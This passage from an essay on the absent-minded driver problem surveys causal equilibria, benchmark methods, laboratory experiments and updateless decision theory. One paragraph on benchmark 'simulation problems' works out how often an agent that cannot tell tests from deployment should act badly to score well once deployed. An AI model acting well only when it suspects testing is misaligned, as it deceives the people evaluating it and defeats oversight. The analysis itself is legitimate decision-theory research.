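CDT equilibria, by contrast, exist in every finite game. In the chase, the policeman is indifferent between his two positions if 1 − p = p², which gives p ≈ 0.62. A driver who uses thirding weights the first exit by 1 and the second by p. Leaving succeeds with probability 1 − w at the first exit and never at the second. Continuing succeeds with probability pw at the first exit and w at the second. The two acts are therefore equally good if 1 − w = 2pw, which gives w ≈ 0.45.

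The equilibrium is poor for the driver. He escapes with probability 0.38, but if he always exited, he would escape this policeman with probability 0.55. Given w, his payoff curve is flat at p = 0.62 only because that is its lowest point. This policy is also his most cautious, since it guarantees a 0.38 chance of escape wherever the policeman waits, but a causal driver does not choose it for that reason.

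To prove that such equilibria exist, Lambert and colleagues extend Gilboa's idea of splitting the driver in two. They replace each information set with as many agents as the maximum number of visits to it on a single path, and assign the visits to these agents at random. No agent in the new game forgets anything. They then show that the new game has an equilibrium in which all agents from the same original information set behave alike, and this shared behaviour gives a policy for the original player. The proof relies on thirding, and they leave open whether equilibria always exist under other rules for belief.

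Their strongest version also excludes threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose the driver can surrender before reaching the highway, for a payoff of 0 to both, and the policeman can stop a fleeing driver by causing a crash in which each of them loses 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the driver surrenders for fear of a crash. But once the driver has fled, the policeman does better to let him onto the highway, where the policeman expects to lose only 0.38. In the stronger equilibrium, the driver therefore flees, and the chase proceeds as before.

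The splitting method can make a game much larger. *Imperfect-Recall Games* avoids this with a function that raises the probability of each act according to its advantage over the current policy. The function's fixed points are the CDT equilibria, and the paper uses it to show that finding a CDT equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

### Committing to a policy

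Halpern and Pass redefine sequential equilibrium, a standard concept that requires each player's policy to be optimal at every information set, including those the players never expect to reach. In their version, each player chooses a policy before the game, possibly at random, then commits to it and remembers it. The policy is optimal at an information set if no other policy would have been better from there on.

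Their beliefs are probabilities of reaching a decision point, not of being there now, so they do not need to add up to 1. To evaluate a policy at the information set, the driver starts from where he could first enter it, which is the first intersection. Every policy then has the same value as it had in the bar, and p = 2/3 passes the test.

In the match-nature game, the agent cannot act on the temptation he faces after left, because he may change his policy only at his current information set and at sets he can reach only through it. But if he may reconsider at only one set at a time, an inferior plan also qualifies as an equilibrium: continue and choose L after left, and stop after right. Halpern and Pass therefore let him consider changes at several sets together. With this addition, every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

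For a single agent, this definition excludes all the inferior policies that are CDT equilibria. But it assumes commitment, so it doesn't explain why a driver who is free to reconsider on the road should keep to his plan.

### Testing methods on large problems

In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues published three kinds of benchmark problems with forgetful agents. They compared eight methods on 61 of these problems, whose trees have from 86 to about 23 million nodes.

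In *simulation problems*, someone tests an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell a test from the real situation. In a simple example, the tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, and runs at most two. Acting badly in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. If the tester makes a new random draw, with the same probability, before the second test, the agent's best policy is to act well about 55 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 2.4. Always acting badly averages 2 and is also a CDT equilibrium.

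*Subgroup detection problems* resemble the game Battleship, except that the player remembers hits and forgets misses. They model a system that looks for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must delete what it learns about unsuitable ones. The third kind consists of randomly generated trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

One of the eight methods is Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global maximum and can prove it has found it. The other seven look only for a CDT equilibrium. Three are forms of gradient descent, which here repeatedly moves the probabilities a small step in the direction that raises the expected payoff. Four are forms of *regret matching*, which keeps a running total for each act of how much better it would have been than the current mixture, and chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. In the driver's original problem, the basic form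 of regret matching starts at p = 1/2, jumps to 1, falls to 1/4, and then moves to 0.73 and 0.66, which is close to 2/3.

Gurobi proved that it had found the best policy in only 17 of the 61 problems. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes it took over four minutes, while regret matching found an equally good policy in about a second. The faster methods also found the best policy in all the other simulation and detection problems for which the paper's main table gives a proven optimum.

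The methods other than Gurobi did less well on random trees. On three trees with 24,000, 35,000 and 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time after four hours, but the best policies it had found were worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69. The best typical results from the other methods were 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65. On larger trees Gurobi often found no policy, so nobody knows how far the other methods were from the best policy.

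Among the faster methods, regret matching usually found policies at least as good as those from gradient descent, and often found them sooner. AMSGrad, a variant of gradient descent, reached an equilibrium most often, in 98 per cent of problems, but the researchers tried 27 settings for it on each problem and reported the best. Regret matching has no settings to adjust. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad took 23 minutes to find a policy worth 15.87, while regret matching took 2 hours 22 minutes to find one worth 16.36.

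None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best policy. If the payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², the best policy is x = 1/2, but regret matching overshoots to 0 or 1 and stays there, with a payoff of 0, unless it starts at exactly 1/2. Gradient descent finds the best policy if it starts close enough. With the driver's payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, both kinds of method settle on always exiting if they start below p = 1/4.

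These experiments use causal reasoning for practical reasons. The standard way to apply regret matching to games such as poker evaluates an act as if the player had made all his earlier choices in order to reach the present information set. For an absent-minded player, it is unclear which choices count as earlier, or whether he was trying to reach the set once or several times. Causal reasoning avoids these questions because it evaluates one visit at a time. A computer can also calculate all the slopes this requires in time proportional to the size of the tree.

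*Imperfect-Recall Games* discusses whether causal reasoning is therefore more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal reasoning makes it easier to find an equilibrium, but an agent also cares how good that equilibrium is. Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, as it is for policies in general.

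## What people do in laboratory versions

Designers can make a program forget something by leaving it out of the input, but volunteers won't forget a choice they made a minute ago just because an experimenter tells them to. People do get into the driver's position in ordinary life, though. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, mention that the mothers of two of them take daily pills for blood pressure and often cannot remember whether they have taken that day's. Economists have run three experiments on the driver's problem, each using a different method to keep people from knowing where they are.

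### Two people in place of one driver

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make subjects absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent model instead. Two people formed a team and received the same payoff. One was randomly assigned the first intersection and the other the second. Each had to choose without knowing which intersection was theirs or whether their partner had already acted, so the design reproduced the driver's uncertainty without requiring anyone to forget anything.

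When Huck and Müller repeatedly paired subjects with new partners at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium in which both partners continue with the planning-optimal probability. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that subjects who played repeatedly with the same partner instead settled on an equilibrium in which one continues and the other exits. Fixed partners can do this because one can get into the habit of continuing and the other of exiting. The driver has no fixed partner, so the random pairings resemble his problem more closely.

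Even so, the design cannot test the assumption that Piccione and Rubinstein dispute, which is that the driver's choice at one exit does not settle what happens at the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry make this assumption, and the experiment builds it in, because a subject whose partner is a different person has no reason to think that his own choice settles his partner's. Deck and Sarangi also worried that subjects might continue more often than they would alone, since exiting may take a decision away from the partner and people seem to like leaving others something to decide.

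### Forgetting under distraction

Deck and Sarangi tried to make individuals really forget. They relied on a psychological finding that people remember less when they attend to two things at once. Their subjects, 54 University of Arkansas students, used handheld computers in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a subject saw a road map with three payoffs between $1 and $5 and chose whether to exit or stay on the highway. In the same five seconds, he could earn ten cents by matching a letter. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, but never in consecutive periods. His first choice on a map applied to the first exit and his second choice to the second. One map had payoffs of $1, $5 and $2, which are the driver's payoffs with a dollar added to each.

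A subject saw every map a second time even if he had exited the first time, in which case his second choice had no effect. This rule, which Levati and colleagues later adopted, removes much of the theoretical dispute. Every trip includes exactly two visits, so thirding and halving agree. If a subject expects to continue with probability q, he is at the first exit with probability 1/2, at the second with probability q/2, and has otherwise already left the highway. With the driver's payoffs, causal and evidential choice then both lead him to continue with probability 2/3. Only a driver who chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, while holding his beliefs fixed, still arrives at 4/9. The experiments can therefore show whether people continue less often than they planned, but they cannot distinguish the four combinations of choice rule and belief rule.

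After the 30 periods, subjects took a memory test that paid 25 cents for each map they correctly identified as old or new. Excluding maps from the first and last periods, they averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. They identified 63 per cent of the old maps as old, but also 55 per cent of the new ones. Deck and Sarangi consider the test generous, since each old map had appeared twice by then. But more time had usually passed since a map's last appearance than between its two appearances.

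The subjects' choices are better evidence. The second exit paid most on nine of the 15 maps. Three of these appeared within the first five periods, when subjects could still tell that a map was new. For the other six, the table gives the percentage of subjects who continued.

| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Best p | Continued on first sight | Continued on second sight |
|---|---|---|---|
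| 1, 5, 2 | 67% | 35% | 35% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 75% | 24% | 29% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| 2, 4, 1 | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 100% | 36% | 38% |

A subject who knew where he was would have continued the first time and exited the second. The two columns hardly differ, so most subjects evidently did not know where they were.

On the driver's map, 65 per cent took the first exit, the worst outcome. Subjects earned about $1.76 on average, less than the $2 they could have had by always continuing. Deck and Sarangi conclude that a substantial number of people get caught in the paradox. The last row of the table, with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, makes this doubtful. On that map, always continuing is best even by the reasoning that leads the driver to 4/9, yet subjects continued about as rarely as on the driver's map. On five of the six maps in the table they continued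 between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, although the best p ranged from 25 to 100 per cent. Perhaps, with five seconds to decide, many of them exited simply because they saw a large number next to an exit.

Subjects also had nothing to randomise with. They could choose differently each time they saw a map, but nearly three quarters made the same choice both times they saw the driver's map. Independent draws at the overall rate of 35 per cent would have matched only about 54 per cent of the time. The 35 per cent therefore partly reflects a mix of people who tended to exit and people who tended to continue, rather than a policy that each of them followed.

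The last phase represented the driver's planning in the bar. Subjects programmed an imaginary car either to exit or to stay on the road at every exit. On the driver's map, 54 per cent programmed the car to stay but had themselves taken the first exit, and only 24 per cent had ended up where their program would have taken them. Levati and colleagues object that the two phases offered different options, because the car had to do the same thing at both exits while a subject on the road could act differently at each. The best program for the driver's map is to stay, but the best policy is to stay with probability 2/3, so a subject could exit on some visits without having changed their mind.

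### Plans and choices made with the same urn

Levati and colleagues removed this difference by giving people the same randomising device at both stages. In their experiment, 144 students in Jena each filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", in any proportion they liked, and a computer drew from it. At the planning stage they filled one urn for both intersections, while on the road they filled a new one each time a map appeared. There was no time limit, and everyone first had 15 minutes to practise with a program that showed the expected payoff of any urn.

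The experimenters used ten sets of payoffs for which the plan and the choice might conflict, including the driver's own multiplied by ten. To make the maps easier to confuse, they showed each set against four background colours and mixed in other maps, so that each participant made 144 choices on the road. For half the participants, forgetting was *induced*. The first urn applied to the first exit, and only the many similar maps could confuse them. For the other half, ignorance was *imposed*. The computer decided at random which of a participant's two urns applied to which exit. Half of each group also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess, which made four groups of 36.

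If people reason as Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend, they have no reason to change their plans. If they choose a new p for the rest of the trip and hold their beliefs fixed, they should settle on two thirds of the best p, which is 4/9 for the driver. The average probability of continuing was lower on the road than in the plan for all ten sets of payoffs and in all four groups. It fell by 31 per cent where the experiment induced forgetting and by 15 per cent where it imposed ignorance. The table shows results for four of the ten sets, from the groups that did not have to guess where they were.

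| Payoffs | Best p | Time-consistent p | Induced: plan | Induced: road | Imposed: plan | Imposed: road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 30 | 75% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 64% | 58% |
| 0, 40, 10 (the driver's) | 67% | 44% | 77% | 53% | 80% | 76% |
| 30, 70, 30 | 50% | 33% | 54% | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| 30, 50, 10 | 25% | 17% | 45% | 31% | 41% | 30% |

The difference between people's plans and their choices on the road was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in 37 of the 40 comparisons. One of the three exceptions was the original absent-minded driver problem in the imposed group shown here.

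Participants with induced forgetting had a clue that the driver lacks. They knew that a map seen early in the session was probably new and a map seen late probably was not, and they continued less often as the session went on. Allowing for this, they continued only about two percentage points more often on a first sighting than on a second, so they remembered very little. A participant who always continued early and exited late would continue about 50 per cent of the time. This could explain part of the fall from 77 to 53 per cent in the second row, but not the fall from 45 to 31 per cent in the last.

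Imposing ignorance prevents participants from using either the clock or their memory to work out where they are, so the smaller gap in those groups is the better measure. Those groups still needed the large number of maps, because a participant who remembered his first urn could have filled one urn with "continue" balls and the other with "exit" balls, like Gilboa's two agents. With the driver's payoffs, he would have averaged 20 instead of the 13.3 that the best single policy earns. Levati and colleagues found no sign that anyone did this.

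Departing from the plan sometimes helped, because many of the plans were poor. Across the ten sets, the average plan had a correlation of 0.91 with the best p, but it was much too high where the best p was low. With payoffs of 30, 50 and 10, the average induced-group urn from the planning stage gives an expected payoff of 30.9, and the average urn from the road gives 32.4, close to the maximum of 32.5. With the driver's payoffs, changing from the planning urn to the road urn lowers the expected payoff from 13.0 to 12.8.

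### Acting as if one knew

In the group with induced forgetting that also guessed which exit they were at, participants facing the driver's payoffs continued with an average probability of 44 per cent, which matches the time-consistent figure of 4/9. They continued with probability 84 per cent when they guessed the first exit and 32 per cent when they guessed the second, so the average could match 4/9 even if hardly any participants had worked out that figure.

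Some of that difference could reflect real memory. But in the corresponding imposed group, guesses were no better than chance, and participants continued with probability 75 per cent after guessing they were at the first exit and 59 per cent after guessing they were at the second. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew which exit they were at.

Results from another set of payoffs support them. When the first exit paid 50, the second 10 and the end of the road 30, always exiting was clearly best, and participants planned to continue only 2 per cent of the time. On the road they continued 23 per cent of the time. None of the theories recommends continuing here. It is right at the second intersection, where it pays 30 instead of 10, but a driver who always exits never gets there. A general liking for exits can't be the explanation either, because people exited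 too rarely.

The gap between plan and choice may therefore come from a mistake about location rather than from the reasoning that Piccione and Rubinstein describe. Suppose a participant thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit and overlooks the possibility that he has already left the highway. Even if he reconsiders only his present act, the only policy he can keep to with the driver's payoffs is p = 1/3. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to ask people what they expect to do at the other intersection, which is the q in the causal calculation. Levati and colleagues, whose experiment appears to be the latest on the driver, asked only where participants thought they were. They proposed extending the work to organisations, where employees may carry out the same policy without knowing whether a colleague has already acted.

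Better data on q would not settle what the driver ought to do. Aumann, Hart and Perry describe how someone should reason if he understands his situation, so people who reason badly about it are not counterexamples. For the same reason, Huck and Müller's result does not prove their account right. Comparing earnings doesn't help either, because the experimenters paid for trips and not for visits. Under that rule, the planning-optimal policy has the highest expected earnings by definition, and nobody in the debate denies this. They disagree about whether a driver who is already on the road should still judge his choice by that standard.

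## Updateless choice and the argument against causal decision theory

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the driver follows the planning-optimal policy on the road without asking where he is. In 2009 Wei Dai explained how the driver could work out that policy once he is at the intersection.

### The trip as a program

Dai wrote the trip as a short computer program that calls a second program, S, which represents the driver's way of choosing, at each intersection. The trip program starts with two random inputs, i and j. It runs S on i, and if S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. If S returns "continue", the trip program runs S on j. The payoff is then 4 if S returns "exit" and 1 if it returns "continue".

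S can read the text of the trip program. It calculates each possible input-output rule's average payoff over all values of i and j. It then picks the rule with the highest average and applies it to its current input.

The random inputs serve the same purpose as a coin. Suppose each input is a die roll. A rule must specify an act for each of the six faces, so there are 64 rules. A rule's payoff depends only on how many faces lead to "continue".

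| Faces on which S continues | Number of such rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 |

S therefore continues on four faces out of six, which gives p = 2/3. Dai noted that it doesn't matter which inputs lead to which act, as long as the proportion is right. S never needs the probability that the current call is the first one. Its calculation covers both calls for every pair of rolls, and changing the rule changes what happens at both.

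If the driver has no randomising device, S takes no input and there are only two rules, and continuing is the better one. A causal driver has no equilibrium in this case. If the driver has only a fair coin, S tosses it. By the same ranking, a coin is worth up to 0.25 to him, and exchanging it for a die is worth a further 0.08. Schwarz complained that the method of Aumann, Hart and Perry picks out a best coin without showing which of the other coins are better or worse. A causal thirder on the road who expects to continue elsewhere with probability 2/3 values all the coins equally.

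Some of Dai's readers were uneasy that randomness could improve a decision, since noise between deciding and acting does not normally help. Others replied that a driver who could remember his past acts would do better still without randomising, and that random inputs are useful only because the problem rules out such memory. One added that a pseudo-random number generator is a kind of memory, because it would produce the same number every time if it did not keep track of its progress. A driver who uses one is therefore carrying a counter that he cannot read. A physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, has no such counter.

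UDT can also handle a driver who has some evidence about where he is. Suppose each intersection has a sign. On 40 per cent of trips both signs read "first", on 40 per cent both read "second", and on the other 20 per cent both are correct, so each sign is right 60 per cent of the time. A driver who always continues at "first" and exits at "second" averages 1.2, less than the 4/3 he could get by ignoring the signs. One of Dai's readers had concluded that a driver should ignore sufficiently weak hints, but Dai answered that the best policy always makes some use of them. In this example, the best policy is to continue with probability 8/9 at "first" and 4/9 at "second", which averages 1.42. The driver finds this policy by comparing pairs of probabilities over whole trips, without working out how likely the sign in front of him is to be right.

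### The argument in five steps

Dai used the driver to criticise professional decision theorists. He pointed out that the test proposed by Aumann, Hart and Perry requires a probability of being at the first intersection and is more complicated than the calculation in the bar. It can also approve several policies when only one is best, and without a coin it approves none. He asked why they did not simply have the driver remember the best plan, or work it out again, at each intersection. He guessed that this solution might seem too obvious to publish or too alien for people to follow, or that it ignores a probability that seems relevant. He also suggested that they were not thinking of an AI, which could change its own decision theory.

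Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, put the case in terms of logical decision theory, a family of views that includes UDT. On these views, an agent should choose as if settling the output of his decision procedure everywhere it runs. A logical decision theorist gets 2/3 from the calculation in the bar and needs no further calculation. He would find it strange if the reasonable choice on the road differed from the best policy, or even required separate reasoning. Yudkowsky also stressed that any problem the driver meets is "strictly of its own making", since nobody is predicting his choice.

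This last point makes the driver an attractive example for critics of CDT. When a predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose in a certain way, causal theorists can reply that someone has arranged to reward irrationality. They can't say this about the driver, because no one has made such an arrangement in his case.

Neither Dai nor Yudkowsky set out the argument premise by premise, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

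1. When the driver reaches an intersection, he learns nothing unexpected and his aims do not change.
2. The right act is therefore the one that the best plan prescribes.
3. A driver who follows CDT holds fixed where he is and what he does at the other intersection.
4. He therefore fails to arrive at the best plan, or arrives at it only as one equilibrium among several.
5. A driver who judges whole policies avoids this failure, so he should choose in that way instead.

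### Does the lack of news support the plan?

The claim that a driver who has learned nothing new should follow his plan goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein, who called it "a quite minimal principle of rationality". But their version is too weak for the argument. It implies only that the driver need not check his plan again, not what he should do if he checks anyway and another act looks better.

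An opponent can also object that beliefs may rightly change without new information. In an example from Aumann and colleagues, a forgetful passenger refuses a ticket at the start and is right to buy it on the road, although he knew all along that he would come to an intersection. So the lack of new information doesn't show that an act that looked wrong in advance is still wrong now.

However, the passenger could have planned this purchase before he set out. His plan can allow for a change of belief that he foresees, and if it does, the change gives him no reason to depart from the plan. One can therefore repair the premise by saying that the driver learns nothing his plan did not already allow for. This is true of the driver, because the formula 4p − 3p² covers every intersection he might come to, including those where he will be unsure of his location.

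The repaired premise still leaves a gap between planning and acting. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, separates the question of whether a person could rationally settle on a plan in advance, if he were sure to follow it, from the question of whether he could rationally perform each of its acts when the time came. The post argues that the answers can differ even if his desires stay constant and his beliefs change in the ordinary way, because he controls only what he does now and should treat his later acts like those of someone else. Similarly, two people who both refuse to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

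The post mainly uses an example with a predictor, and mentions the driver only as someone whose beliefs change too oddly for us to expect agreement. But its argument applies directly to a driver without a coin. In the bar he compares exiting everywhere with continuing everywhere, but on the road he compares exiting once with continuing once. On this view he now has different options, so he has not changed his mind about anything.

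The comparison with the prisoners is not quite fair, because each of them can blame the other for the bad outcome. A driver who exits because a single exit looks better does so at the first intersection and gets 0, and nobody else contributed to that. He knows in advance that the same reasoning would lead him to the same act at any intersection where he used it. Whether this should affect his choice depends on whether he is choosing an act or a way of reasoning.

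### Resolute choice

UDT resembles an older view called *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even where he would have acted differently without a plan. A *sophisticated* agent instead predicts what he will want to do at each stage and adopts only a plan he will be willing to carry out. A sophisticated driver without a coin has no plan he can adopt in the bar, because he can foresee abandoning either one. A resolute driver decides to continue, does so, and gets 1.

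The updateless driver does the same, but not because he once made a plan. If he got into the car without thinking, he can still work out at the intersection what he should have planned, whereas a resolute driver would have no plan to keep to.

The two views also differ if the driver planned badly. In Aumann, Hart and Perry's example with three exits, the best plan is always to exit. They held that a driver who mistakenly chose one of the worse equilibria, such as continuing with probability 1/2, should keep to it on the road. If he chose some other policy, or none, "he will have some hard thinking to do". Under UDT, he would drop the mistaken plan and exit.

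One of Dai's critics argued that he had misread Aumann, Hart and Perry. According to the critic, they had never given up the best plan, and offered their test only to show how a driver who insists on reasoning at an intersection should do so. Dai replied that they approved of the planned act but did not let the driver recalculate the plan on the road. The remark about hard thinking supports Dai, since a driver who could redo the calculation would have little left to think about.

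Their advice is more sensible than it may look. Suppose the driver has been continuing with probability 1/2 and works out the best plan only now. The probability that he has already passed the first exit is 3/7, and exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 50/7. On average, he gains nothing by switching to the better plan now. That plan yields 7 instead of 6.5 only if he would also have switched at the first intersection. UDT therefore has an advantage in this example only for a driver who reasons that way throughout the trip.

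An updateless driver does not always keep to p = 2/3 either. The driver discussed earlier seldom notices what he is doing but, when he does, can reset p for the rest of the way. Noticing is a separate input, so the best policy can prescribe a separate response to it. The driver should continue with probability 2/3 when he does not notice and switch to 1/3 when he does. A resolute driver who planned to use 2/3 throughout would have a lower expected payoff.

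### Is the other choice really independent?

Most writers accept that a causal driver holds his act at the other intersection fixed, but Schwarz suggested in 2008 that the driver should not. Schwarz argued that q, the probability of continuing that the driver expects of himself elsewhere, describes what he would do at any intersection. The driver's present choice much more plausibly affects what he does at any intersection, since this is one of them, than what he does at some other one, where its effect may be unclear. If so, q depends causally on p, and even a causal driver should let the two vary together. A causal halfer would then choose 2/3, as an evidential halfer does.

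One can answer this by replacing p with two numbers, one for the present intersection and one for the other. The driver's choice sets the first and leaves the second unchanged. Schwarz replied that the driver is absolutely certain that he chooses alike at both intersections, so when he considers a value of p, he should ignore every possibility in which his choices differ.

That reply seems weak. A person can be certain that two things match without either of them depending on the other. The reply also works only if the driver is completely certain that his choices match. If he has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping at one of the intersections, he must consider the possibilities in which his choices differ, and a causal theorist will again ask what his present act would cause in them. It would be strange if such a small doubt changed how he ought to choose.

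Schwarz's suggestion also helps only halfers. A thirder who lets q vary with p chooses 0.53 instead of keeping to the best plan. A causal thirder therefore avoids a worse choice by making the assumption that critics attack, that q stays fixed when p changes.

Schwarz had another reason to want both theories to agree with the calculation in the bar. If CDT escaped the paradox and EDT did not, causal theorists would have a decisive argument against EDT that did not rely on intuitions about predictors, which he found "too good to be true".

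Yudkowsky would accept this description of CDT but say that it describes a flaw in the theory. The driver's two choices come from one procedure, so on this view he should not vary one while holding the other fixed, whether or not either causes the other. In Dai's program, S appears twice, and any change to S affects both calls. A causal theorist can answer that the two calls are still separate events. The driver's hand could slip on the wheel at one intersection and not at the other, and an agent who asks what his act would cause is asking about only one of these events. Dai's program shows what would follow from a different S, but not that the driver is choosing S when he turns the wheel.

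### Does a causal driver miss the best plan?

For the driver's original problem, the claim that CDT misses the best plan is too strong. If a causal thirder can randomise, the best plan is the only policy that passes his test. The best plan still passes if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1, although Schwarz wrote in the 2008 draft that no policy would then satisfy Aumann, Hart and Perry's conditions. The planning payoff in this version is 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2. A thirder who expects to continue with probability 1/2 at the other intersection finds that exiting and continuing are each worth 2, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

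A causal agent who chooses in the bar also picks the best plan, because a policy he adopts there affects what he does at both intersections. If he could install a decision procedure in himself before setting out, he would install one that follows this policy. It is reasonable for him to want this, since binding himself in advance is an option he will lack later, though critics may take it as an admission that CDT is the wrong theory to use on the road. With the usual payoffs and a coin, the driver can follow the plan without binding himself, as long as he has some way to break a tie.

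The existence of worse equilibria, such as always exiting when the payoffs are 1, 0 and 2, supports the premise better. But a driver who remembers the best plan and expects to follow it has no reason to switch to a worse equilibrium. Aumann, Hart and Perry could say that this is the purpose of planning. The objection applies fully only to a driver who never planned or has forgotten his plan. He may expect to follow a worse equilibrium, and CDT then gives him no reason to deviate from it.

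CDT does worst when the driver cannot randomise, or has to pay each time he does. Even if he remembers the best plan perfectly and fully expects to follow it, he may prefer another act. Dai included the case without a coin among his complaints, and it is the clearest example of CDT's alleged failure. A defender of CDT has to say either that the driver is rational to exit and get 0, or that no choice is rational for him. Board's lopsided driver also abandons a best plan, but a theory of choice is not to blame, because he does so after drawing the wrong conclusion about where he is.

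The fourth premise is therefore true of only some drivers. Whether it refutes CDT depends on how seriously one takes those drivers. Someone who thinks that a randomising device is always available will see little more than a coordination problem. Piccione and Rubinstein thought it far from obvious that such devices are available, and for anyone who agrees with them the problem is much more serious.

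### Belief on the road

Some of Dai's readers declared the puzzle solved because they had found the double count behind the 0.53 answer. Dai disagreed. He wrote that the hard part was finding a general method that makes the right decisions and, if possible, also makes sense as an account of belief. UDT made the right decisions but did not use the probability of being at the first intersection.

One reader proposed that the driver reverse the usual order by choosing p first and then calculating his location probabilities. Those probabilities depend on how he decides, the reader argued, so he cannot use them to decide. This is consistent, and after settling on 2/3 the driver can be a thirder and assign probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection. But this belief then plays no part in his choice, whereas people ordinarily choose as they do partly because of what they believe.

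Bets do not show which belief an updateless agent should have, either. If the forgetful passenger follows UDT, he will pay up to $33.33 for each of his tickets, just as a thirder would. If the seller issues only one ticket per trip, however many times the passenger agrees to buy, his limit falls to $25, as if his probability of reaching the end had never changed. He can work out the right price under either arrangement without deciding how likely the car is to reach the end. A defender of UDT may say that he needs nothing more to act well, but anyone who thinks there is a correct level of confidence for him to have will find the theory incomplete.

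Another reader described a method, credited to the economist Uzi Segal, that does use location probabilities on the road and still gives 2/3. Let V be the value of facing an intersection for a driver who continues with probability p. If he is at the first and continues, he will face another intersection that he cannot tell from this one, so he values continuing there at V as well. At the second intersection the policy is worth 4 − 3p. Under thirding,

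V = [pV + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p),

and solving for V gives 4p − 3p², exactly the payoff in the bar. The driver is a thirder, calculates on the road, and strictly prefers p = 2/3.

The method works because the V on the right-hand side offsets the extra weight that thirding gives to longer trips, but its justification is harder to accept. If this is the first intersection, the driver knows that the next one is the second, where the best policy is worth 2. But he assigns it V, which is 4/3, because that is the value he will assign when he gets there and no longer knows where he is. It is odd for him to rely on a later, less informed judgement when he can already work out the better one. Still, a driver can use Segal's equation to reach the updateless answer without giving up location probabilities.

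### Which standpoint, and how to reach it

UDT also requires a standpoint from which to judge policies. The bar seems the natural choice for the driver, but it is not always clear what counts as the best plan. For example, suppose the motel is closed on half of all nights, and on those nights he has to sleep in his car, which is worth 0 to him. In the bar he hears on the radio that the motel is open tonight, but he has forgotten this by the time he reaches an intersection.

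The best policy, judged after the bulletin, is p = 2/3. Before the bulletin, the end of the highway is worth only 1/2 on average, so a driver who will forget the news has an expected payoff of 4p − 3.5p², which is highest at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. On the road he can work out only the 4/7 policy. If he follows it, his expected payoff tonight is 1.31 instead of 1.33.

A resolute driver who remembered the number 2/3 would do better. But he would have planned on 1/2 if he had heard that the motel was closed, so he can infer from the number that it is open. In effect, he has not forgotten the bulletin. "Follow the best plan" could therefore mean following the plan that was best given what he knew in the bar or the one that was best given what he knows now.

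If the driver remembers the bulletin on the road, it no longer matters whether he judges policies from before or after he heard it. A policy can then use one p for nights when the motel is open and another for nights when it is closed, and he can choose the best value for each separately. The choice of standpoint matters when he forgets what he has learned, or when someone has predicted what he would do in circumstances he now knows did not arise.

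The most extreme updateless standpoint, before *any* observation, is also hard to describe. The driver learned the layout of the road from experience, and it is unclear what probabilities he should give to other layouts if he sets that experience aside. A defender of updateless choice can say that the driver may start from the bar, because he remembers the layout there and would reach the same answer from any earlier standpoint.

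Finally, UDT may be hard to carry out. With a die, the agent already has 64 rules to choose from, and the number doubles with each further input the agent can tell apart. The driver's calculation is short only because every rule reduces to a single probability p. For forgetful agents in general, finding the best policy is NP-hard. This is an objection to UDT as a practical method, but it doesn't show that the best policy is the wrong standard, any more than the difficulty of chess shows that a player shouldn't try to find the best move.

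A further difficulty, which more computing power would not remove, is finding where the agent's choice enters the problem. Dai's program marks these places for the driver by calling S by name twice. One contributor to the discussion of UDT called this the "simple" version and distinguished it from a "general" one, in which the agent has only a description of the world and must find every place where its own decision procedure is at work. He thought the simple version was complete and correct for the problems it covers, but admitted that it might look trivial, since it amounts to treating the problem as a one-player game and playing the best strategy. He considered many problems in the general version unsolved, mostly because real agents cannot work out all the logical consequences of what they know.

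Dai also said that UDT applied mainly to single agents and that extending it to multiple agents looked very hard. People who each judge policies from their own prior standpoint can still face a prisoner's dilemma at the planning stage. The driver avoids this problem because the person at the other intersection shares his aims, information and way of reasoning.

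## Newcomb's problem as a return to the same state

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, is the most famous problem on which causal and updateless agents disagree. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that he would take that box alone.

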